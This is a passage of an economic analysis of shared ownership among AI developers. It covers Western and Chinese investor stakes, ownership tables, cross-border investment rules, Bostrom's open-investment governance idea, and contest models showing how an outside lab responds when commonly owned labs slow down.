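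An existing investor's refusal to invest again could still hurt a company if it scared off others. Leccese points out that outsiders take such a refusal as a bad sign, which might explain why nobody rescued many of the lagging drug companies. A refusal should matter less for Anthropic, which has been able to sell shares on the stock market since its listing in November 2026. OpenAI is more exposed because it still relies on private investors.

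Amazon is closer to the venture firms in these studies, because it owns a large share of Anthropic and provides money in instalments. But it isn't clear from them whether Amazon would favour Anthropic or OpenAI. It backed Anthropic first, and in Leccese's study the companies that investors backed first did worse. It has put more money into OpenAI but owns a larger percentage of Anthropic. Unlike the venture firms, it also sells computing to both companies, which gives it a reason to keep both of them spending.

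In Leccese's model, a shared investor's choice also depends partly on φ, which measures how badly one lab's success would hurt the other. Investors value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, and OpenAI has been trying to raise money at a similar valuation. If investors expect both labs to prosper, φ is low and a shared investor has no reason to drop either. But the same valuations could reflect a smaller chance of an enormous prize that only one lab can win. In that case φ is high, and a shared investor would want to concentrate money on the leading lab, which would probably speed it up.

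None of these studies measures how long companies test products before selling them. The FDA decides that for drugs and surgical devices, so a start-up still faces the same tests if its investor holds it back. No US regulator sets equivalent tests for AI models, and a lab with less money could save time by testing less.

The drug findings probably apply best to smaller AI developers that still depend on a handful of venture firms. An investor with shares in both OpenAI and a struggling newcomer might well stop funding the newcomer, or push it towards a specialised product that does not compete with ChatGPT. That would leave fewer companies at the frontier and avoid some duplicated spending, but OpenAI would have just as much reason to hurry to stay ahead of Anthropic and Google.

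## How far do Western portfolios reach into Chinese AI developers?

A fund that tracks the world's stock markets owns a little of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi, all of which train AI models. American and Japanese investors also own a large part of ByteDance, the parent of TikTok. But the Western owners have almost no influence over these developers. An outside developer is one in which the shared owners hold no meaningful stake, or hold one without influence, and most Chinese developers meet this definition because the shared owners lack influence.

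The table covers ten Chinese companies that train their own large models. Listed companies name their biggest shareholders, but nobody publishes a total for index funds. Private companies publish very little about their owners, so some of the figures are old.

| Developer | Stock market | Who controls it | Foreign and index-fund holdings | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | New York and Hong Kong | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most of the board | Global funds, no published total; SoftBank has sold almost all of its old stake | 2024 |
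| Tencent | Hong Kong | No majority holder; founder Ma Huateng owns about 8% | Prosus, a Dutch company, just under 25%, plus global funds | End of 2024 |
| Baidu | Nasdaq and Hong Kong | Founder Robin Li, with most of the votes | Global funds, no published total | 2024 |
| Xiaomi | Hong Kong | Founder Lei Jun, with about a quarter of the shares and nearly two-thirds of the votes | Global funds, no published total | 2024 |
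| ByteDance | Private | Founder Zhang Yiming, reportedly with most of the votes | About 60% with global investors, by the company's own account | 2023 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Hong Kong since January 2026 | A group around its founders | Open to global funds since listing, no published total; a Saudi fund invested in 2024 | 2024–2026 |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong since January 2026 | Founder Yan Junjie, whose shares carry extra votes | Open to global funds since listing, no published total; Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund bought shares in the offering | January 2026 |
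| Moonshot | Private, has filed to list in Hong Kong | Founder Yang Zhilin; split of votes undisclosed | Undisclosed | September 2026 |
| StepFun | Private, planning to list in Hong Kong | Undisclosed; Shanghai government funds are important backers | Undisclosed | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Private, preparing to list in Shanghai | Founder Liang Wenfeng | No direct foreign investor known | Autumn 2026 |

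### The listed groups

Chinese listing rules are part of the reason Western funds own so much of the older companies. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (Cong, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how companies had to show profits before they could list at home, and how the government limited the number of listings. Fast-growing technology companies rarely had the profits, so many of the best listed elsewhere. Tencent listed in Hong Kong in 2004 and Baidu on Nasdaq in 2005.

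Global index funds now buy Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi automatically, but in small amounts. In 2025 all Chinese companies together made up about 3% of MSCI's all-country index, a standard measure of the world's stock markets, while American companies made up more than 60%. S&P 500 funds held none of these four developers.

A holding that makes up a small part of a very large fund can still be a noticeable share of a Chinese company. Suppose the fund family from earlier, with 8% of Alphabet, also holds 3% of Alibaba and 3% of Tencent, which is plausible for one of the largest managers. If a dollar of profit moves from Google to Alibaba, the family loses 8 cents and gains 3, a net loss of 5 cents. If the dollar goes to Anthropic instead, the net loss is nearly 6 cents. By this measure, the family's stake in Alibaba is at least as large as its stake in Anthropic.

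Zhipu and MiniMax also went public in Hong Kong this year. The Decoder's *Chinese AI startups beat Silicon Valley to the public markets* put Zhipu's expected value at about $6.6 billion and MiniMax's at around $4 billion. By September Zhipu was worth $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). A company of that size is usually big enough for the main emerging-market indices, provided enough of its shares trade freely.

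### Private companies with foreign investors

ByteDance is the big exception to the idea that private Chinese companies are closed to Western money. Its long-standing shareholders include the American trading firm Susquehanna and the investment firms General Atlantic and Carlyle. If foreigners still own 60% of ByteDance, as the company has reported, their stake is larger than the combined stake of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Anthropic.

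Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had a more mixed group of backers. China Money Network lists Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG, and reports that Meituan, China Mobile and the Chinese private equity firm CPE joined in May 2026. HSG was Sequoia Capital China before its American parent split it off in 2023 under political pressure in Washington. Sequoia now backs both OpenAI and Anthropic. Before the split, the Sequoia brand invested in leading AI companies in both the US and China, but the American and Chinese firms now have different partners in charge.

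American savers may still own a little of these companies through venture funds. US pension funds and university endowments were major backers of China-focused funds for years, according to AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*. The savers own a share of the fund, which owns a share of the start-up, and only the fund's managers deal with the company.

Western portfolios also reach Moonshot through Alibaba, which disclosed that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot by March 2024. Later funding rounds have probably cut that share considerably. With Alibaba at 36%, the fund family with 3% of Alibaba would have had a look-through stake of 1.1% in Moonshot, about the same as its stake in Anthropic through Alphabet.

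Western companies could profit from Moonshot without owning shares in it. China Money Network reports that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi on their clouds in return for part of the revenue. A cloud company with such a contract would earn more when Kimi sold more.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Before that, Liang Wenfeng, who founded and funded it, held nearly 90% of the company, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. He made the largest contribution to the June round, about $3 billion. Most other investors had to invest through a partnership he manages and agree not to sell for five years.

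DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in the autumn, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, which draws on Chinese company registers, says that 31 new partners invested through a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Tencent and the battery maker CATL each contributed 9.5653% of the partnership's capital, which gives Tencent an indirect stake of 1.65% from this round. Tencent had also invested about 10 billion yuan in June, and its total stake is about 4% after dilution from the shares issued since. Liang would still own roughly two-thirds if he bought nothing in the second round.

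The partners World Journal names are all Chinese companies or investment firms that operate mainly in China. Western funds therefore hold DeepSeek mostly through Tencent. With 3% of Tencent, the fund family would own about 0.12% of DeepSeek. Even Prosus, with nearly a quarter of Tencent, would own about 1%. If DeepSeek took a dollar of profit from Google, the fund family would lose 8 cents through Google and gain about a tenth of a cent through DeepSeek.

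### Investors on both sides

Some investors own much larger stakes in both Western and Chinese AI developers than an index fund does. SoftBank has at least 8% of OpenAI and, through its Vision Fund, an old stake in ByteDance. Baillie Gifford took part in one of Anthropic's private funding rounds, and Scottish Mortgage, a British investment trust it runs, has held ByteDance shares for years. General Atlantic has backed ByteDance and Anthropic. None of them publishes enough about these holdings to show whether the Western or the Chinese one matters more to it.

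Singapore's state investors also have stakes in both American and Chinese AI developers. GIC helped lead a funding round for Anthropic. Temasek has invested in Anthropic and has long owned shares in Alibaba and Tencent.

Gulf governments tend to invest in American and Chinese labs through separate bodies. Abu Dhabi's AI investor MGX has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while the emirate's main sovereign fund bought shares in MiniMax's offering. Prosperity7, the venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, invested in Zhipu in 2024. These governments also want to host data centres and sell electricity and computing to AI companies. Like the suppliers discussed earlier, they would earn money when labs spend, so they seem unlikely to use their shares to press for a slower race.

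The US government has made it harder to invest in both American and Chinese AI companies. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, said in early 2024 that its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings, which had reportedly included ByteDance. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. An investor that cares more about access to American chips and models than about its Chinese shares has reason to sell them too.

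### Common ownership inside China

Ownership overlaps much more among Chinese labs than between OpenAI and Anthropic. Tencent owns part of all five start-ups in the table below and also trains its own models, so it is a cross-owner as well as a common owner.

| Investor | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Zhipu | MiniMax | StepFun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | None known | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known |
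| IDG Capital | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes | None known |
| Meituan | None known | Yes | Yes | None known | None known |
| China Mobile (state-owned) | Yes | Yes | None known | None known | None known |

The names come from reports on each company's investors, including Business Standard's *Two more Chinese AI players prepare for IPOs* for Zhipu and MiniMax and The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026) for StepFun. The sizes of most stakes have not been published. Alibaba is also a supplier. *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August* (Leung, 2026) mentions a reported agreement that gives Moonshot about 20,000 Nvidia chips to train its models.

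Prices suggest that shared investors have not softened competition in Chinese AI, though it would be a good place to look for that effect. DeepSeek released a cheap model called V4.1 Flash in September, three months after Tencent became a shareholder, and the share prices of MiniMax and Zhipu fell. Tencent owned part of all three companies. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that one widely shared price chart had a "DeepSeek death zone", where rivals would struggle to survive unless they beat DeepSeek on quality or price.

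One episode can't settle the question, because prices might have fallen further if the labs had shared no investors. But the terms of DeepSeek's fundraising explain why Tencent could not have stopped the release. According to World Journal, most outside investors got no votes, little room to negotiate and limited information about the company. They accepted these terms because investors were offering more money than DeepSeek wanted.

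Tencent may not have wanted to stop it anyway. World Journal says that most of the industrial investors mainly wanted to use DeepSeek's technology in their own products. Tencent can put a good, cheap model into WeChat and its cloud services, and may earn more from that than it loses on its shares in Zhipu and MiniMax.

The Chinese state is also a common owner. It owns China Mobile, and state money made up more than a fifth of DeepSeek's second round. Shanghai's municipal and district governments back StepFun. China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put about $150 million into DeepSeek, much less than it had planned, according to Mint. The fund invested directly rather than through Liang's partnership, and The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that the fund was the only outside investor to keep its voting rights.

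A state that owned every lab would save money if the labs duplicated less of each other's work, but Beijing also wants China to depend less on American technology and does not judge the labs by their profits alone. If it decided to slow them down, it would hardly need the votes of a $150 million stake. Its regulators have already opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*.

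### What a foreign shareholder actually owns

Many foreign shareholders in Chinese technology companies do not own the business that trains the model. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in parts of the internet and telecoms industries. Companies get round this with a structure that lawyers call a variable interest entity, or VIE. Mondaq's *红筹架构迎严监管* (2026) explains the arrangement, which works roughly like this:

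1. Foreign investors buy shares in a company registered offshore, usually in the Cayman Islands.
2. The offshore company sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in China.
3. The subsidiary signs contracts with the Chinese operating company, which belongs on paper to the founders or other Chinese citizens and holds the licences.
4. The contracts pass the operating company's profits to the subsidiary and give it the right to make decisions.

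The offshore company controls the operating company through contracts and owns none of its shares. If the founders broke the contracts, foreign shareholders would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to get around a Chinese ownership rule.

Alibaba's early shareholders found out how weak this position can be. In 2011 it emerged that Alibaba had moved its payments business, Alipay, to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said Alipay needed a Chinese owner to get a licence. Yahoo then owned about 43% of Alibaba and SoftBank about 30%. Yahoo said it learned of the transfer only afterwards, although Alibaba maintained that the board had discussed it. Despite their combined majority, the two investors could not keep Alipay in the company, though they later negotiated compensation.

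Founders also keep control in more ordinary ways. Lei Jun's shares in Xiaomi and Robin Li's in Baidu carry extra votes, like Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta. Alibaba gives every share one vote, but its partnership of senior managers nominates most of the directors and can appoint temporary ones if shareholders reject its nominees.

The profit weight shows how much difference this makes. Suppose three fund families each hold 8% of Microsoft and 3% of Alibaba, and every other shareholder has a very small stake. If every share counted fully toward control, Microsoft's weight on Alibaba would be 0.03 ÷ 0.08, or about 0.38. Alibaba's weight on Microsoft would be 0.08 ÷ 0.03, or about 2.7. That is above the usual ceiling of 1 because the families own more of Microsoft than of Alibaba, so they would gain if Alibaba gave up a dollar of profit to earn Microsoft 40 cents.

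No Alibaba manager would do that, and no shareholder could force one to, because of the partnership's hold on the board. Alibaba's real weight on Microsoft is therefore close to zero. Microsoft's shareholders, by contrast, can replace its directors. The raid described earlier is profitable only if the raider's weight on its target is below 0.17, so the formula predicts that Microsoft would not raid Alibaba, but Alibaba would raid Microsoft. Real weights are probably lower than the formula implies, but any restraint would come only from Microsoft.

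### State shares and the Party

The Chinese government can influence a company while owning almost none of it. Since the mid-2010s, state bodies have taken "special management shares", which the press often calls golden shares. These are usually about 1% of an important subsidiary and come with a seat on its board. In 2021 an entity owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese operating company and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. State investors took similar stakes in media subsidiaries of Alibaba. Global investors own about 60% of the ByteDance group, but they sit on the board of the offshore parent, which is further from the business.

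Chinese law also requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the large technology groups all have Party committees. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often these committees change business decisions. The government also intervenes more openly. In November 2020 it stopped the stock-market listing of Ant, the payments group that grew out of Alipay, two days before trading was due to start. Five months later it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. Alibaba's foreign shareholders lost a great deal of money and had no part in either decision.

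### American limits on buying in

American law treats a purchase of listed shares very differently from a private investment. The US Treasury's current rules took effect in January 2025 and sort investments in Chinese AI companies into three groups, as Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains:

- Americans may not invest in a company that develops AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that trains a model with a very large amount of computing (10²⁵ operations for most models).
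- They must notify the Treasury if the company's systems have certain other uses or pass a lower computing threshold (10²³ operations).
- They may invest freely in the rest.

By outside estimates, DeepSeek's V3 model, from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An American investing in its developer would therefore only have had to notify the Treasury, as long as the company had no prohibited uses.

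The Treasury now wants to abolish the three groups. Congress passed the COINS Act in December 2025 to give the programme a firmer legal basis, and the Treasury published proposed rules in October 2026. The rules would ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's power or purpose. The Treasury calls these "super intelligence" systems because an executive order told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". Even a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model would count as a developer, according to Holland & Knight.

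The ban isn't in force yet. The Treasury asked for comments by 7 December 2026, and the current rules stay in effect until it finishes the new ones. Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules* gives the statutory deadline as 13 March 2027.

Both versions exempt publicly traded shares and registered funds, which include ordinary mutual and index funds. An American fund that could not have joined a private funding round for Zhipu can therefore buy its shares now that they trade in Hong Kong. Zhipu's place on the US Entity List does not prevent this, because the list restricts exports to the company, not purchases of its shares.

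But the exemption has a condition that matters more for common ownership than the ban does. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) explains that investors lose the exemption if they get governance rights, such as a board seat or an unusual veto, that go beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. In terms of the profit weight, the law therefore lets American funds profit from a stake in Chinese AI developers but discourages them from gaining control.

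The Treasury has also started to punish small violations. In October 2026 it announced its first penalty under the programme, a $200,000 penalty against Amidi, the parent of the Silicon Valley start-up accelerator Plug and Play. A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had put about $90,000 into a robotics company called Noematrix without notifying the Treasury. Under the proposal the Treasury could also order investors to sell.

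Americans can own even listed Chinese shares only as long as the US government allows it. In January 2021 the Defense Department added Xiaomi to a list of alleged Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. Xiaomi sued, a judge blocked the decision in March, and the department took the company off the list in May. Other Chinese companies on the list, including the big telecoms operators, lost their New York listings. If the government used that power against Alibaba or Tencent, American index funds would have to sell their shares, and most of the overlap in ownership between Western and Chinese developers would disappear.

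### Chinese limits on letting investors in

Beijing is also restricting American investment in its private AI companies. In April 2026 regulators told several of them, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it, according to AsiaOne, citing Bloomberg. They also told ByteDance not to let shareholders sell to American investors without permission. ByteDance's existing foreign owners can keep their shares, but an American fund that wants to sell may not be able to sell to another American fund.

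Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up, for more than $2 billion helped prompt China's securities regulator to discourage start-ups from listing through offshore parent companies, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. Beijing eventually blocked the deal. Before March 2023, companies with offshore parents did not need the regulator's approval to raise money abroad. The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China* reports that in November 2026 the regulator told law firms that any company that had set up an offshore parent since March 2023 must move that parent to the mainland before listing elsewhere.

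Approvals had already slowed. The Straits Times reports that the regulator approved six Hong Kong listings by such companies in 2026, down from 50 the year before. A law firm's figures suggest that the 2025 number was closer to 26, which would make the drop smaller but still steep.

Moving a company's ownership from an offshore parent back to China takes six to twelve months and can be expensive. In the method Mondaq describes, each investor gets the same percentage of the Chinese company as it held in the offshore one, either by buying shares or by paying in new capital. The offshore company buys back its own shares and closes. If contracts tied the two companies together, lawyers have to cancel them first. Foreign investors can run into the ownership restrictions that made the contracts necessary, and some may have to sell.

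Moonshot has already moved to a Chinese corporate structure. StepFun began the same move earlier in the year. Two people told The Standard that a Chinese structure suited StepFun because it had so much state money. Companies that make this move can still sell shares to foreigners in Hong Kong. Moonshot, valued at about $50 billion in its last private funding round, plans to list there in early 2027, and American funds could then buy its shares under the listed-share exemption. Until then, neither the Chinese nor the American government wants Americans to invest.

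DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai instead. The regulator made this possible in June by extending a listing standard for young, unprofitable companies to AI developers, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). That removes much of the pressure to go abroad that Cong and colleagues described. Foreigners can buy shares in Shanghai through a trading link with Hong Kong, but a single foreign investor may own at most 10% of a mainland-listed company, and all foreign investors together at most 30%. Liang's partners have also agreed not to sell their shares for five years. Few shares will be available at first, and Western funds may not own a noticeable stake in DeepSeek until the 2030s.

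### Would wider ownership help?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed that far more people should own the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which one or more corporations would develop AGI within a government framework for responsible development. Governments would also encourage shareholding from many countries, reduce the risk that investors' property would be seized, and strengthen the companies' internal governance. Countries could add international agreements where these were useful and possible.

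Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo imperfectly resembles. He offers it without much conviction, so that people can compare it with other plans, such as a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project or a new international organisation. Its main attraction is that people already understand shares and property rights. *open global investment comparisons and critique*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, adds that individuals and foreign governments could invest, and that the companies would most likely be American.

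Wide ownership could make an AI race less bitter. Suppose Chinese investors owned 10% of Anthropic. If Anthropic took a dollar of profit from a lab those investors fully owned, they would get 10 cents back. They would still want their own lab to win, but they would lose a little less if it didn't. This would work even if the investors had no votes, so the founders' control of Anthropic would not matter.

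Chinese investors would have difficulty buying shares in American companies. A US government committee reviews foreign investments for security risks, and in a 2025 memorandum the president told it to restrict Chinese investment in American technology. Buying small stakes on the stock market is easier, but China limits how much money its citizens may take abroad and does not let them spend that allowance on foreign shares. Most Chinese savers can invest in American companies only through funds with a government quota for investing abroad.

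Washington's proposal would stop Americans from investing privately in Chinese developers, and Beijing is telling those developers to turn Americans away. Only the stock market remains open, but foreigners face a 30% limit in Shanghai, and the shares they can buy in Hong Kong carry little influence.

Property rights are the weakest point, because Bostrom's model depends on investors believing that they will keep what they own if AGI becomes enormously valuable, and they have reasons to doubt it. Ma moved Alipay out of Alibaba, Washington nearly forced Americans to sell their Xiaomi shares, and Beijing stopped Meta from buying Manus. Those assets were worth little compared with what investors expect of AGI, so governments would have more reason to interfere with AGI companies. Bostrom's model includes a lower risk of expropriation, so somebody would first have to reduce that risk. A treaty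 could help, but Washington and Beijing would each have to give up powers over AI companies that they have spent 2026 extending.

Even if wide ownership worked as Bostrom hopes, any slowdown under the model would come from the safety rules that governments set through the framework and the agreements. A shareholder in Jakarta with 0.001% of Anthropic would share in its profits but have no more effect on its training schedule than an index fund has now.

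Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes putting development itself under joint control, through an international project with a legal or practical monopoly on AGI. The project would be designed to prevent the leading country from using it to become a dictatorship. It is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that Western governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members owned shares in proportion to their use of the system and had votes in proportion to their shares. Such a project would give its owners the say over development that Bostrom's shareholders might lack.

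Intelsat also shows what can happen when a rival stays out. The United States began with about 61% of Intelsat. The Soviet Union did not join, and in 1971 it set up a competing network, Intersputnik, with its allies. China joined Intelsat in 1977, after relations with Washington had improved and the satellites were already flying. The second network did little harm because satellite operators could work side by side without much trouble, but if China stayed out of an AGI project, the project's members would still face the same outside developers they face today.

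## If commonly owned labs ease off, does an outside rival gain?

Satellite operators could work alongside an outside rival, but AI labs and their outside rivals compete for the same customers. In most economic models of such competition, an outsider gains when some of its rivals hold back, and it often gains more than they do. Economists first worked this out for mergers, which are the extreme case of common ownership because two firms with a profit weight of 1 on each other behave like a merged firm.

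Salant, Switzer and Reynolds's *Losses from Merger* (1980; journal version *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, 1983) studies an industry of identical firms that each choose how much to produce, with a price that falls as total output rises. Suppose three firms have no production costs, and the price is $120 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm sells 30 units at $30 and earns $900. If two of them merge, the merged firm cuts its output because it now gains from a higher price on both firms' sales. The outsider responds to the higher price by producing more. The merged firm and the outsider then each sell 40 units at $40 and earn $1,600. That is $200 less than the two merging firms earned together before, and $700 more than the outsider earned.

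In this kind of market, a merger lowers the merging firms' combined profit unless at least 80% of the firms join. Adding members can make the loss bigger. With 12 firms, for example, a merger of seven loses more than any smaller merger. The industry's total profit always rises after a merger, so the outsiders gain more than any amount the merged firms lose.

Outsiders do not always respond by expanding. When firms compete by setting prices, a price rise by the merged firms lets the outsider raise its own price too. The merger is then profitable for its members, though the outsider still gains more. The outsider benefits either way, but it offsets part of the merged firms' restraint only if it expands. In an AI race, it therefore matters whether an outside lab would speed up or slow down when the others slow down.

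### Three labs and one prize

Suppose labs A and B share owners who hold no stake in lab C. All three compete for a prize worth V, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each unit of effort costs a dollar. A and B each value the other's profit at λ times their own, while C values only its own profit.

Call the three labs' efforts a, b and c, and their total X. An extra dollar from A raises A's own chance by (X − a) ÷ X² and lowers B's chance by b ÷ X². A keeps spending until the last dollar earns back exactly a dollar, after counting the harm to B at the weight λ:

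V × (X − a − λb) ÷ X² = 1

C's condition is the same without the weight:

V × (X − c) ÷ X² = 1

Comparing the two lines gives c = a + λb. Since A and B are alike, they both spend the same amount, x, and C spends (1 + λ)x. Putting these into C's condition gives the results:

- A and B each spend 2V ÷ (3 + λ)²
- total effort is 2V ÷ (3 + λ)
- C's chance of winning is (1 + λ) ÷ (3 + λ)

The table uses a prize of $9 billion. Amounts are in billions of dollars. Expected profit is the chance of winning times the prize, minus the lab's spending.

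| Weight λ | A and B spend, each | C spends | Total | C's chance | Expected profit of A and B together | C's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 33% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.16 | 1.80 | 2.09 | 5.70 | 37% | 2.09 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 2.20 | 5.14 | 43% | 2.20 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 |

As the weight goes from 0 to 1, total effort falls by 25%, which slows the race, but C's own effort rises by 12.5% and its chance of winning goes from a third to a half. Unlike the merged firms in the earlier example, A and B make slightly more money by easing off, but C gains five times as much as they do together.

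A weight of 0.16, which Anthropic would put on OpenAI if control followed ownership, has a much smaller effect. If both labs use that weight, total effort falls by about 5% and C's chance rises to about 37%. But OpenAI's weight on Anthropic was only about 0.08 by the same calculation. With 0.16 for one lab and 0.08 for the other, total effort falls by about 4% and C's chance is about 36%. When the founders' actual voting power is taken into account, both weights are below 0.01 and total effort falls by less than 0.5%.

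Shared owners can slow the race much less when there is an outside rival, C. If A and B were the only labs, their total effort would be (1 − λ)V ÷ 2, so a weight (λ) of 0.16 would cut it by 16%. A weight of 1 would cut it to zero, since the owners would collect the prize whichever lab won. With C in the race, A and B have to keep spending to have a chance against it.

### When the outsider pushes harder, and when it relaxes

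In this contest, C's best effort equals V × p × (1 − p), where p is C's chance of winning. This is largest when p is one half, because extra effort affects the result most when the contest is close. As A and B ease off, C therefore increases its effort until it has an even chance of winning, then reduces it.

Suppose a government capped the combined spending of A and B at $1 billion. C would spend $2 billion, less than the $2.25 billion it spends against fully merged rivals, and would win two times out of three. With a cap of $250 million, C would spend $1.25 billion and win 83% of the time. Total spending would fall from $6 billion in an even race to $3 billion under the first cap and $1.5 billion under the second, mostly because A and B would spend less. Under the tighter cap, C would also spend $750 million less than in an even race, because it would be so far ahead that it wouldn't need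 to try as hard.

C never makes up for the whole cut. Starting from an even three-way race, C adds about 25 cents for each dollar that A and B withdraw, and less as they cut further. So shared owners who slow their own labs also slow this race as a whole.

Fear of a shared disaster gives C another reason to ease off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to use for research. More research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by bringing it to advanced AI sooner, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. In the main scenario, the labs put half their computing into research, get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the last two numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project,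 a forecasting group, and set the rewards for speed so that the labs would choose 50%. The model is therefore better for comparing cases than for making predictions.

In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule holding all three labs to that level would reduce it to 6%. One lab's restraint achieves only about 27% of the rule's reduction in risk, even though the other two partly follow.

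When one of the three labs slows slightly, the other two also slow if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. Both responses arise because the slowdown improves the other labs' odds. A lab that already expects most of a huge prize gains proportionally less from going faster. With a smaller prize, the main effect is that the lab's chance of winning moves closer to one half, where extra speed matters most.

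Gan's labs have no shared owners, but a profit weight is easy to add. A lab in the model accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces the accumulated risk by enough, and Gan calls the required reduction the lab's hurdle. For each of three evenly matched labs it is 8.3% a month. If A and B put a weight of λ on each other, their hurdle becomes, in per cent a month,

(0.75 + 3.75 × (2 − λ)) ÷ (1 + λ)

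The 0.75 comes from the labs' impatience for profits, and the 3.75 from the prize money a lab can expect to take from each rival by arriving earlier. Lab A now counts only part of what it takes from B as a gain, and it also cares about the risk its speed imposes on B.

At a weight of 0.16, the hurdle falls to 6.6%. On Gan's numbers, A and B would then put a little under a quarter of their computing into research, about half as much as before. They would arrive only four to five months later, because their computing capacity keeps growing. C would hardly change its pace, its chance of winning would rise to about 41%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to a little under 70%. The weight has a much larger effect here than in the simple contest, mainly because Gan assumes that each extra month of safety research is very valuable. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%,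 the labs would have far less reason to wait.

Most other recent models of AI races leave out the third lab. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and lists this among its limitations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) has two states. The leading state may pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state has a reason to cut corners to catch up. An outside lab that trails the commonly owned ones would be in the trailing state's position.

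### Changing the assumptions

The simple contest assumes that C is as efficient as A and B, learns nothing from them, and competes for a prize that only one lab can win. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | C's chance with no shared owners | C's chance at a weight of 0.16 | Change in total effort at 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple contest | 33% | 37% | −5% |
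| C pays twice as much for the same effort | 0% | 7% | −7% |
| C copies a quarter of the leaders' progress and also does its own research | 38% | 42% | −5% |
| C can only copy | 20% | 20% | −16% |
| All three labs sell similar services side by side | 33% of sales | 37% of sales | −2.5% |

Total effort falls in every row. C gains ground in every row except the one where it can only copy.

### An outsider with higher costs

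Suppose a unit of effort costs A and B $1 but costs C $2, perhaps because C has worse chips. With no shared owners, A and B spend $2.25 billion each. C's first unit of effort would then add $2 to its expected prize money and cost $2, so C stays out.

When A and B ease off, C has a reason to enter. Its chance of winning is λ ÷ (2 + λ), which reaches one in three at a weight of 1. At that weight, total effort is a third lower than if A and B competed as usual, but the shared owners earn less. A and B's combined profit falls from $4.5 billion to $4 billion because C takes a third of the prize on average.

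Owners who foresaw this would not want A and B to hold back at all, because the two labs' most profitable joint plan is to keep spending $4.5 billion, just enough to keep C out. Salant and colleagues similarly pointed out that a merged firm that anticipates outsiders' reactions never loses from merging, because it can always keep producing as much as before. The usual profit-weight formula assumes that managers ignore these reactions, so it may overstate how much a well-informed common owner would want its labs to slow down when an outsider could enter.

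A much weaker outsider, however, would stay out of the race. C enters only if its costs are less than 2 ÷ (1 − λ) times those of A and B, which is about 2.4 times when the weight λ is 0.16. If C's costs were three times theirs, A and B could cut their effort by the full 16% and keep all the savings. Whether shared owners gain from a slower race therefore depends on how far behind the outsider is.

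The effect on entry also depends on who owns the entrant. *Free entry* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) finds that overlapping ownership generally leads to less entry into a market, but in its model the firms deciding whether to enter share owners with the other firms. If a start-up's investors also own A and B, some of its profit would come at the expense of their stakes in those labs. C's backers lose nothing when it takes customers from A and B, so common ownership may discourage start-ups with the same investors as A and B while making room for an outside rival like C.

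### When the biggest spender always wins

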